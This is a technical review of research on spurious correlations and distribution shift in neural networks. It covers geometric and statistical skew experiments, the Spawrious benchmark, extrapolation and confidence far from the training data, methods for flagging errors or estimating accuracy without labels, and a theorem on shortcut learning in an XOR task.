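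The network trained on the skewed set was again the less robust of the two. (The appendix says the opposite in one place, naming the model trained on the "non-skewed" data as less robust, but it gives statistical skew as the reason, and the main text and the figures agree that the skewed set did worse.)

### Why the control network was not fully robust

The network trained on the CIFAR-10 control set, which had neither skew, also lost some accuracy when the lines changed. The theorems imply that, on easy-to-learn tasks, a linear classifier trained on such data ignores the spurious feature. This result shows that the implication does not hold for networks in general. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how networks train and learn representations.

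The test design may also have contributed. Each network trained at a single value of B, either 0.1 or 1, but the tests varied B from −1 to 1. A negative B makes every bright line dark and every dark line bright. Since only ten of the 16 patterns appear in training, this can produce a pattern the network was not trained on. Unfamiliar colours could change a network's predictions even if it had learned no link between colour and class.

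The small number of distinct images also complicates the comparison. The skewed set has 455,000 examples but only 5,000 different photographs, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the researchers note that this lowered overall accuracy. A network trained on so few photographs will often get only weak evidence from the shape in a new one, so even a modest weight on the lines can change its prediction. The gap between the two networks therefore depends on how poorly they learned the shapes as well as on the counts, and it would probably be smaller with more photographs.

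The comparison is still valid because the two sets contain the same distinct examples, so a training method unaffected by counts would do equally well on both. The experiment shows that unequal counts are enough to make a network less robust, but not that they account for most of its errors. The digit experiment is cleaner because it uses six times as many distinct images, and of simpler objects.

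### The obesity data

A max-margin classifier can isolate geometric skew because it ignores how often an example occurs. Nagarajan and colleagues used one on the obesity data. They put the three lowest levels of obesity in one class and the three highest in the other, and dropped a middle level. This left 1,892 people, 729 of them for testing.

The spurious feature was again the use of public transport. In the original data it agreed with the label for about 47% of people, so it was almost useless as a predictor. The max-margin classifier gave it only 0.008 of the weight norm and classified everyone in the test set correctly.

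The researchers then drew a biased training set, in which the public transport feature matched the label for 581 people and differed from it for only 10. The feature's share of the weight norm rose to 0.12, about 15 times its previous value. Test accuracy was 99.5% for people whose public transport feature matched the label, but 57.2%, not much better than guessing, for those whose feature didn't.

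This is stronger evidence than the digits in one respect, because the norm's rise on the digits could come partly from memorising images. Here, the 19 features other than public transport are far too few to memorise hundreds of people, so the rise must come mainly from people who are hard to classify.

However, the classifier could still have memorised the minority group, because nineteen features are enough to separate almost any ten people, whatever their labels. It may have fitted the ten exceptions through accidental details instead of the features that indicate obesity.

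The choice of spurious feature also breaks one of the constraints on easy tasks. The researchers encoded each person's usual transport as five yes-or-no features (automobile, motorbike, bike, public transport and walking) and treated public transport as spurious and the other four as invariant. Someone who answers "no" to all four must use public transport, so the invariant features determine the spurious one. The classifier can therefore use the spurious correlation through any of the five features, so the share of 0.12 may understate its reliance on transport.

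The earlier test of statistical skew on these data, with majority shares of 75% and 85%, had a weaker control than the image experiments. The majority and minority groups had equal numbers of distinct people, but not the same people, so their invariant features were not identical. Each training set had 500 examples, so the minority groups could contain at most 125 and 75 people. If no minority example was a copy, the two training sets differed in their number of distinct people as well as in the majority's share.

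### A gap without known correlations

Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, tested whether the two skews explain all failures under distribution shift. They built a dataset without any conceivable spurious correlation between interpretable factors (properties a person could name, such as the background). Classifiers still did worse on out-of-distribution data than on data like the training set, which suggests that the skews don't explain every failure.

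This result agrees with the imperfect control network on CIFAR-10, but it leaves several explanations open. A correlation may remain in properties that nobody can name, such as faint textures. The new data may also be inherently harder, for example because the invariant features change between training and testing. The second constraint on easy tasks rules out this possibility, and the skews were never meant to explain it. The result counts against the idea that balancing the known factors is enough, but not against either theorem.

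All three researchers then helped to create *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations. The team used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in front of six backgrounds, and an automatic captioning model to help discard pictures without a visible dog. The benchmark has two designs, each with three difficulty levels.

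In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures have a background that all breeds share. At test time, each breed appears only on another breed's training background. On the hard level, for example, most bulldogs in the training data are in the jungle and most dachshunds are in the mountains, but all the test bulldogs are in the mountains.

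In the many-to-many design, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share another pair. The background therefore narrows the answer to two breeds, but the classifier needs the dog's shape to choose between them. At test time, the two groups of breeds swap backgrounds.

The table shows accuracy on the shifted test data after ordinary training, for residual networks of two sizes pretrained on ImageNet.

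| Design and level | 18 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72% | 77% |
| One-to-one, medium | 70% | 77% |
| One-to-one, hard | 66% | 71% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 73% | 84% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51% | 53% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47% | 59% |

On data like the training set, accuracy was 98–99%. A classifier that used only the background would get every shifted picture wrong, so these networks must have used shape for many of them. Their mistakes were still related to the backgrounds. On the hard one-to-one level, the most common error was labeling a dachshund "labrador", and the test dachshunds stood in snow, as most of the training labradors had.

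Within each design, the pooled training data have the same proportions at all three levels, and only the pairing of breeds with backgrounds changes. Yet the larger network's accuracy ranged from 53% to 84% in the many-to-many design, so counts alone do not determine how much a spurious feature lowers accuracy. Lynch and colleagues chose the levels by trying out random pairings and offer no theory of why some are harder. Some backgrounds may be easier to tell apart, which would fit the theory of geometric skew, where the size of the spurious feature matters. The researchers also tuned the training settings on only one level of each design, which may account for part of the difference.

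*Spawrious* doesn't separate the two skews. No training picture shows a breed on the background it has in the test set. The many-to-many design has no minority group. This corresponds to p = 1, where even the four-point dataset produces a classifier that relies on the background.

### Looser uses of the two terms

Lynch and colleagues describe geometric skew as an imbalance between groups of data points that induces a spurious correlation. This definition is much closer to what Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues originally defined geometric skew as a gap between two weight norms, which can exist even when the groups are equal in size. Lynch and colleagues also stress that their classes are perfectly balanced but the groups within each class are not. For example, 97% of a breed's pictures can share one background.

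Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) use the term "statistical skew" loosely in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*. They trained small networks on points from four circular clusters, a task much like the four-point dataset, and used the term when varying the share of the data in which the spurious correlation held. They varied this share by adding and removing different points, not copies, so the geometry could change along with the counts.

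Ordinary training was robust until the share reached about 99%. At that level, the researchers also stretched the clusters into ellipses. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, and only when the clusters were longer in the direction of the spurious feature. The researchers conclude that networks trained by gradient descent are robust on easy tasks, unlike the max-margin classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues.

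The two sets of results are compatible. On the four points, gradient descent learns a classifier that puts weight on the background but makes no mistakes if the background only switches sides, so accuracy under that kind of shift would not reveal the weight. The clusters also have sharp edges, so under the theory of Chaudhuri and colleagues they should have little geometric skew.

### Equal counts, unequal geometry

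The duplication test keeps the geometry balanced and makes the counts unequal, but an experiment could also do the reverse. With the digits, for instance, one could put 30,000 distinct images in the majority group, choose 300 of them for the minority group, and copy each 100 times. Both groups would then have 30,000 examples, so there would be no statistical skew. But 300 distinct digits should take a much smaller weight norm to fit than 30,000, so the geometric skew would be severe.

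The theory predicts that the two designs will differ over the course of training. To illustrate this, we use the earlier worked example of geometric skew, with majority examples at (y, 2y), minority examples at (5y, −2y), and the same number of examples in each group. We follow the gradient of the exponential loss numerically from zero weights. The table compares the resulting ratio w_sp/w_inv with its values on the four-point dataset at p = 0.9.

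| Training time, t | Unequal counts, balanced geometry | Equal counts, unequal geometry |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

With unequal counts, reliance on the background is strongest at the start and slowly fades. With equal counts and unequal geometry, reliance starts at zero and grows toward the max-margin value of 1. In the second case, the minority examples are far from the boundary, so the classifier soon fits them well and their gradient shrinks. The majority examples then dominate the gradient and increase the background's weight. Before t = 2, the classifier mislabels a majority example whose background has switched.

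Nobody appears to have run this design on a network with as much control as in the duplication test, but two experiments come close. In one, Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, kept the number of images with the spurious feature fixed and changed which images had it. The feature was a line through the centre of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of that class. They first trained a 20-layer residual network on the original data and ranked the images by their error early in training. They then added the line to either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images and trained a new network.

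The test images all came from a different class and had the same line drawn on them. The network assigned almost none of them to the first class if the line had been on the easiest training images, and nearly all of them if it had been on the hardest. Between these extremes, the number of errors rose faster and faster as the training images with the line got harder.

The network's reliance on the line over the course of training also fits the theory. When the images were easiest, the network relied on the line during the first half of training and then largely stopped. When the images were hardest, its reliance stayed level or grew. The loss on an image that is easy to recognise by shape soon becomes low, so using the line does little to reduce it further, while a hard image continues to push the network toward the line.

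Mulchandani and Kim found a similar pattern in celebrity portraits, where some of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing a small number of the hardest portraits of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of these portraits, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. Accuracy on women with glasses therefore depended much more on which examples with the spurious feature were removed than on how many.

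These experiments are not an exact converse of the duplication test, because their training sets had no minority group that could be made equal in size to the majority. No training image from another class carried the line, and no woman wore glasses. Difficulty varied only among the examples that agreed with the spurious correlation.

The other experiment effectively has equal groups, although Sagawa and colleagues designed it to study network size. They trained on the celebrity portraits with a reweighted loss, which multiplies each example's loss so that every group has the same total weight. With whole-number weights, this gives the same gradient as copying examples from the small groups until all groups are the same size, but the large groups still have many more distinct portraits.

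A large network trained on the reweighted data fitted every training example, but its worst-group error was above 60%. Discarding portraits until all groups were the same size reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%, even though only 3.4% of the data remained. All groups had equal weight in both cases, but only the reweighted data had unequal numbers of distinct portraits. This suggests that geometry, or the ease of memorising a small group, caused the difference. However, hair colour in a portrait is not always clear, so the invariant feature is noisy and the task is not strictly easy-to-learn. The noise account of spurious features could therefore also explain part of the difference.

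## Inputs in regions the training data cover thinly or not at all

In the experiments described so far, the feature that shifted at test time was correlated with the label in training. Nagarajan and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy after shifts in features with little or no visible connection to the label. In these experiments, the test inputs came from regions with few or no training examples.

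### Green cats and dogs

One experiment used 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers set the red channel to zero and filled the green and blue channels with copies of a single channel at different strengths. Bluish photographs had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and greenish photographs had the reverse. The researchers made a random 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training photographs greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. All the test photographs were greenish.

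When 0.1% of the training photographs (about 18) were greenish, a residual network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The drop was smaller when 10% were greenish.

Colour alone doesn't help predict the label here, but the difference between the blue and green channels does. If u is the copied channel, blue plus green equals u in every photograph, so the sum is an invariant feature. Blue minus green equals 0.9u in a bluish photograph and −0.9u in a greenish one. Nearly all the training photographs are bluish, so the difference is usually a slightly fainter copy of the photograph, which the network can use to recognise the animal. In a greenish photograph the copy is a negative, so the same weights turn evidence for a cat into evidence for a dog.

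Nagarajan and colleagues treat this evidence from the difference as a hidden spurious feature, which agrees with the label for the bluish majority and tends to disagree for the greenish minority. The norm argument then applies as before, because fitting a handful of greenish photographs requires little norm.

A linear example gives a sense of the damage. Suppose that blue minus green equals B·u in every training photograph. The smallest-norm classifier then weights the sum and the difference in the ratio 1 to B. In a new photograph where the difference is B′·u, the animal's contribution to the score is

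(1 + B·B′) / (1 + B²)

times its size in training. For B = 0.9 and B′ = −0.9, this is about 0.1. The contribution still has the right sign, but the classifier's constant b has not shrunk with it. Training balanced b against contributions ten times as large, so b can now outweigh the animal and send most photographs to the same class.

The formula also fits a version of the experiment with handwritten digits. The training digits were brighter in one channel, and the test digits appeared only in the other (B′ = −1). Accuracy dropped, but it stayed high when the training digits were equally bright in both channels. In that case B is 0, and the formula gives 1 for every B′.

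The greenish minority had to be much smaller than the minority groups in ordinary spurious-correlation tasks to cause a similar drop. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the spurious feature. A solid background colour separates the classes widely, whereas the difference between channels separates them only as well as cats can be told from dogs.

This experiment extends the theory more than it tests it. The difference is a copy of the animal's shape, so it violates the third constraint on easy tasks, which requires independence from the invariant feature. The bluish photographs also outnumbered the greenish ones by 999 to 1, so statistical skew may have contributed to the drop.

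### A brighter line in one channel

In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues drew a vertical line down the middle of the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, equally bright for all ten classes. They also compressed the channel's range of values by a factor of nine, which left only a faint copy of the picture behind the line. When they changed the line's brightness at test time, a residual network's accuracy fell by at least 27 points.

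This task breaks the fifth constraint on easy tasks, because the third channel mixes the line with the picture. The faint picture in the third channel is slightly useful, so the network puts weight on that channel's pixels, including those under the line. A brighter line changes the score through those weights. The line's brightness never varied in training, so training did not teach the network to ignore it.

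A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers erased the picture from the third channel and left only the line, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. Networks were also more robust when half of the training images had a horizontal line, which gave them some variation to learn from.

Gaussian perturbations did not cause the same failure. To see why, suppose a linear classifier gives the same weight w to each of the 32 pixels under the line. Brightening all 32 by δ changes the score by 32δw. Random changes of typical size δ move the image about as far, but their effects on the score partly cancel, so it typically changes by only √32·δw, about 5.7δw. The effect of a shift therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

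### Many weak pixels

In a third experiment, the spurious feature did predict the label, but each of its pixels did so only very weakly. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each handwritten digit a second channel of 784 pixels, each either off (0) or on (0.1). Each pixel was on with probability p in images of one class and 1 − p in images of the other. The training data combined images with p = 0.55 and p = 0.60. At test time p was 0, and accuracy fell to 0%.

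A single pixel identifies the class with probability p, which is only 0.55 or 0.60, but the number of lit pixels is far more reliable. With p = 0.55, one class averages 431 lit pixels and the other 353, each with a standard deviation of 14, so a cut-off halfway between them classifies 99.75% of the images correctly. With p = 0.60, it misclassifies fewer than one image in a hundred million. The count gives the wrong class for almost no training images, so there is effectively no minority group.

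The test also did more than reverse the correlation. With p = 0, the count is either 0 or 784, which is 392 away from the cut-off, compared with an average distance of 39 or 78 in training. The spurious evidence was therefore wrong and five to ten times as strong as in training, and no training image had looked remotely like the test images.

### What a ReLU network computes far from its data

Most of the networks in these experiments are built from ReLU units, which set negative results to zero. With one input x and one layer of units, the network computes

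f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each unit bends the function at a single breakpoint, x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. To the right of the last breakpoint, every unit with a positive wᵢ is active and every other unit is off or constant. The slope there is constant and equals the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units.

The same holds with many inputs and many layers. The network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Any straight path away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The training data influence the function there only by shaping the functions in regions near the data, and there are no examples to check whether its outputs far away are right.

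*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with small networks trained on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. A network of GELU units, which are smoother and common in language models, also grows in a straight line, and at x = 200 it returns about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. All three networks fit the training interval almost exactly, so their accuracy there does not indicate how they will differ outside it.

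ReLU networks extrapolate correctly in some cases. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a network trained on an interval around zero continues both with almost no error. According to Rocha and colleagues, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must determine which function it is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its training data cover only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

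They conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. That seems too strong for classifiers, since a score can be far from its ideal value and still have the right sign, which is all the correct label requires.

The second condition is more useful for spurious features. On the four-point dataset at p = 1, for example, a linear classifier can represent the right rule, but the data can't show whether shape or background determines the label.

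### Why confidence can rise or fall

A classifier's confidence is usually its highest softmax probability. The network computes these probabilities by exponentiating the class scores and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If confidence always fell as inputs moved away from the training data, low confidence would be a warning sign of the errors described above. Two well-known results seem to conflict on whether it does.

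*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. The scaled input eventually reaches an outermost region where each class score is linear, so the leading class pulls further ahead at a constant rate. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a lead of 20 gives 99.9999998%. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this rise but doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes a mild condition, that no two classes have scores with the same slope in every direction in such a region.

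Hein and colleagues also proved that in a radial basis function network, by contrast, all class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. The units in such a network respond only to inputs near stored training points.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that confidence tends to fall in ordinary networks too. On eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved toward a constant as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the proportion of each class in the training set.

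Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the network's internal features. The weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. By the last layers, the network's constants largely determine the output. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the remaining constants gave a prediction close to the class proportions.

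For a dataset of Amazon reviews, the researchers made the shift stronger by keeping only the shifted examples that the network had misclassified. This choice favours the study's conclusion because misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence anyway, so that dataset is weaker evidence than the others.

Rocha and colleagues suggest that the two results hold in different settings. They point out that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit, that normalisation layers keep features bounded, and that for distant inputs in high dimensions the network's output depends on little more than its constants. The limit on softmax probabilities doesn't resolve the conflict, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about those probabilities. Normalisation layers aren't essential, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without them.

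A simpler explanation is that one result changes the length of the input and the other mainly changes its direction. If an input has length r and makes an angle θ with a weight vector w, its score is

r·‖w‖·cos θ.

Hein and colleagues let an input's length r grow without limit while its angle θ to the weight vector w stays fixed, but they note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Kang and colleagues also assume bounded inputs in their theory. Because these bounds limit r, an unfamiliar image differs from the training images mostly in θ. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given w. A random input would have to be about 55 times as long as a perfectly aligned one to get the same score, which bounded pixel values rule out.

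If this is right, confidence should stay high when a shift follows directions to which the network gives weight. Kang and colleagues report exceptions that fit this prediction. Images deliberately altered to cause errors produced larger features than ordinary images did, and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the images moved the predictions toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

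A change in a spurious background is another shift of this kind, because training has given the background weight. Suppose an animal scores 1 on its usual background, and β of that score comes from the background. The same animal then scores 1 − 2β on the opposite background. If β is 0.6, the score is −0.2, so the classifier is wrong but has low confidence. If β is 0.95, the score is −0.9, so it is wrong with nearly the same confidence as in training. Low confidence is therefore more useful for detecting these errors when the classifier relies moderately on the background than when it relies on it heavily.

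### Distance as a warning sign

An alternative is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Rocha and colleagues argue that this distance can be misleading. They trained six networks to predict sin(x² + y²) on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, then tested them at 2.2 to 4. Because the function repeats, anyone who knows the rule can work out 56.3% of the test answers from values inside the training range. These points were, on average, farther from the training data than the other test points (1.16 against 0.82), and the six networks disagreed more about them.

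But a warning based on distance would still have been right for both groups of points. The networks' average error was 4.43 on the points that the rule determines and 4.21 on the others, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. The experiment shows that a model that has found the rule can answer a distant question, but this doesn't mean that a given network will answer it correctly. The networks' disagreement was more misleading than distance, since it was only about a quarter as large as their error.

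Distance alone predicts errors poorly on photographs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 20 ways of ranking an image classifier's predictions from most to least trustworthy. A common measure of how good such a ranking is is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5. The table gives averages over 77 shifted test sets for three networks trained on ImageNet.

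| Network | Confidence | Distance to nearest training features | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method, which combines confidence with a more selective distance. It works in these steps.

1. Take the network's last-layer features for the training images it classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most.
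2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the confidence to percentiles, using validation images that the network classified correctly.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

The first step matters because, as Shin and Kim found, distances in the full feature space mostly repeat what confidence already measures. They add information about whether an image is unusual for its predicted class in ways that the classifier's output barely reflects.

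The tests covered five networks with 77 shifts each, or 385 combinations. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of them on the main measure, which tracks the error rate among accepted predictions as a system accepts more of them. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its worst loss was 0.0002. However, the gains were small where confidence was already good, as with ViT-B/16, and CANARY can hardly do much worse than confidence because confidence gets 70% to 95% of the weight. Artificial corruptions such as noise and blur made up 375 of the 385 combinations, but the gains were largest on natural shifts, such as drawings of familiar objects.

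Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY misses an image that looks typical of the wrong class. A spurious feature can cause an error by making an image look that way. In the earlier example of geometric skew, cows on grass are at (1, 2), camels on sand at (−1, −2) and the few cows on sand at (5, −2). An ordinary cow moved to sand is at (1, −2). Its nearest training example is a camel, at distance 2, while the nearest cow is at distance 4. The classifier labels it a camel, and a comparison with nearby examples would support that label.

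Adding a less selective distance to a good warning signal can even make the warning worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. The AUROC was 0.82 for this distance and 0.92 for confidence. Combining the distance with confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) gave only 0.88. Gogulapati notes that logistic regression, which was used to combine them, aims for accurate error probabilities rather than the best ranking.

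The study also measured how many predictions a system could accept with a statistical guarantee of at most 5% errors. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the system could accept 84.8% of test images using entropy and 80.6% using the three-part combination. With 250, no threshold could be certified for either distance or the combination.

With a sample of only 250 images, the guarantee was very hard to meet because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. To qualify, a rule had to accept at least 171 images with no errors or about 220 with one error, and no rule could qualify with two. The network misclassified about 7% of images, or about 18 in a typical sample, so a score had to place nearly all of these errors among its least trusted images. The small sample therefore partly explains the failure, though confidence and entropy were subject to the same test.

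These results come from a single training run on one dataset, and Gogulapati did not test the system under any distribution shift, despite its name. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it would not cover cows on a new background.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A score that can't identify individual errors may still indicate how many there are. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes Average Thresholded Confidence. This method uses labelled data from the original distribution to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate on that data. The share of new, unlabelled examples below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data.

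The theory behind the method uses an easy-to-learn task of the kind Nagarajan and colleagues defined. The invariant feature lies on the correct side of zero at a distance m, which is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The spurious feature is −1 or +1. The paper proves that the estimate is correct at every correlation level for any linear classifier with a positive weight on the invariant feature.

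For example, suppose m is distributed uniformly from 0.1 to 1, and the classifier has weights of 1 on the invariant feature and 0.5 on the spurious one. Majority examples score m + 0.5 toward the correct class, so the classifier always gets them right. Minority examples score m − 0.5, so it gets them wrong when m is below 0.5, which happens 44% of the time. If 10% of the original data are minority examples, the overall error rate is 4.4%.

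The threshold is an absolute score of 0.2, and 4.4% of examples fall below it. All of them are minority examples with m between 0.3 and 0.7, which again make up 44% of the minority. If the minority's share rises to 90%, the method correctly predicts an error rate of 40%.

The total is right even though the method often picks the wrong examples. Half of the examples below the threshold, those with m between 0.5 and 0.7, are correct. The most confident errors, those with m between 0.1 and 0.3, are above it. These two groups are the same size, so the mistakes cancel.

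They stop cancelling if the invariant feature also changes. Suppose m now ranges only from 0.1 to 0.6, as if the animals had become harder to recognise. With a 90% minority, the true error rate is 72%, but the method predicts 54%. The result therefore depends on the second constraint on easy tasks, which keeps the invariant features the same in training and testing.

No method can avoid such assumptions. The paper proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct labels. Otherwise, the same unlabelled photographs could have different correct labels, and any method would give the same accuracy estimate whichever labels were correct.

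In practice the method did well on many shifts. On natural variants of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. It did worse when the broad classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. The table shows the estimates' average error, in percentage points, for four sets of ImageNet classes.

| Set of classes | Same kinds as in training | New kinds |
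|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

The other methods in the comparison were off by more than 20 points on new kinds of object in all four sets. New kinds of object change the invariant features, so the threshold from the original data may no longer match the error rate. A developer with only unlabelled photographs may not be able to tell this case from a harmless change of background.

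## Nonlinear networks, capacity and the order of learning

The theorems on both skews are about linear classifiers, which can use shape and background equally directly. In a photograph, however, the colour of the background shows up in a simple average of the pixels, but no weighted sum of pixels picks out the shape of a cow. A network has to learn to compute the shape, and by the time it does, it may already be using the background to fit most of the training set.

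LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed one of the simplest tasks of this kind in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

### XOR beside a linear shortcut

Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature and matches the label with probability p. The rest are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so a linear classifier can't use them, but it can use the third.

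The network has one layer of ReLU units. Its score is the average of a·max(0, w·x) over the units, where w holds a unit's input weights and a is its output weight. Four units are enough to compute the XOR rule exactly, as

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|).

Training starts from small random weights, minimises the logistic loss and draws a new random batch at every step, so memorising examples does not help. Given the label, the first two numbers also have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. The task therefore has no source of geometric skew.

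With learning rate η, training goes through three phases.

1. For about √(log d / d)/η steps, the signs line up. A unit with a positive output weight moves toward a positive weight on the third number, and a unit with a negative output weight does the opposite. Some weights start with the wrong sign and have to cross zero.

2. For about log log d/η steps, the spurious weights grow exponentially. A larger output weight makes the input weight grow faster, and the reverse. By the end of this phase the network's prediction is the third number on almost every input.

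3. For most of the remaining time, growth slows. Let γ be the average score of majority examples toward the correct class. Minority examples then score about −γ. Each step changes a spurious weight w_sp by roughly η·w_sp·(p − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), so growth fades as ψ(γ) approaches p.

The XOR weights also grow exponentially in the second phase, but they start smaller by a factor of about √d. A ReLU unit is linear except where it bends, so only inputs near the bend help it learn XOR. In the third phase, the growing score γ reduces the growth of the XOR weights by a further factor of about e^(−γ), because the majority examples already fit and contribute little, and there are too few minority examples to compensate.

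Theorem 3.2 states the outcome. Suppose that the minority share 1 − p shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and that the learning rate, width, starting weights and batch size lie within certain ranges. Then, after about log(d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C,

- accuracy on the majority group is at least 1 − d^(−C),
- accuracy on the minority group is at most d^(−C).

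As d grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. An earlier analysis showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no spurious feature, so the difficulty of XOR alone can't explain the failure.

The theorem describes the network at one stage of training and doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. The condition on the minority share is less extreme than "vanishing" suggests, because 1/ln d falls slowly, from 0.22 at d = 100 to 0.07 at d = 1,000,000. But the theorem gives no constants, so we can't use these figures to determine whether it applies to a particular dataset.

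### What carries over from statistical skew

At the start of training, the pull toward the third number is proportional to 2p − 1, exactly as in the first step on the four-point dataset. The point at which growth stops is familiar too. Setting ψ(γ) = p gives

γ = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is twice the ceiling on the spurious weight in the four-point example.

A formula from Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explains the factor of two. Suppose a network's score is c from the true feature plus s from the spurious one on majority examples, and c − s on minority examples. Its average logistic loss is then

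p·log(1 + e^(−(c+s))) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^(−(c−s))).

For p = 0.9, the value of s that minimises this is 2.20 when c = 0, 1.28 when c = 2, and 1.10 when c is large. The first value is the XOR network's ceiling, reached before it has learned anything about XOR. The last is the linear ceiling. Learning the true feature therefore removes only half of the spurious contribution. (Qiu and colleagues write that the best s goes to zero as c grows without limit, but under their own formula it goes to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and only its share of the score vanishes.)

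Other parts of the XOR result have no linear counterpart. In the XOR network, the spurious feature dominates when the true feature has barely begun to grow, so minority accuracy collapses. On the four points, the weight on shape grows from the first step, and with B = 1 the classifier never mislabels the minority. The spurious weight in the XOR network can also shrink later in training, whereas on the four points it only rises under the exponential loss.

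### When the minority share stays fixed

That later decline is the reason to expect a better outcome when p is constant. In that case, the score γ overshoots ln(p/(1 − p)), the spurious weights start to shrink, and the XOR weights can grow more.

LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this preliminary. In simulations with d = 100 and ten units, several units learned the XOR rule at around step 500 if the minority share was large enough. Those units had small spurious weights while others kept large ones, so the network split into two parts. In wider networks with a large enough minority share, accuracy eventually became perfect on both the majority and minority groups.

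They also proved a lemma about a single idealised unit whose spurious weight has already reached its ceiling. The true feature then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

The table gives this rate and the time at which the true feature overtakes the spurious one, if its weight starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| p | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
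|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 404 |

At strong correlations, cutting the minority share tenfold makes the wait five to seven times longer. The lemma is implausible near p = 0.5, where the rate falls to zero, because networks do learn XOR when the spurious feature carries no information. The zero rate comes from a simplification that ties the unit's output weight to its spurious weight.

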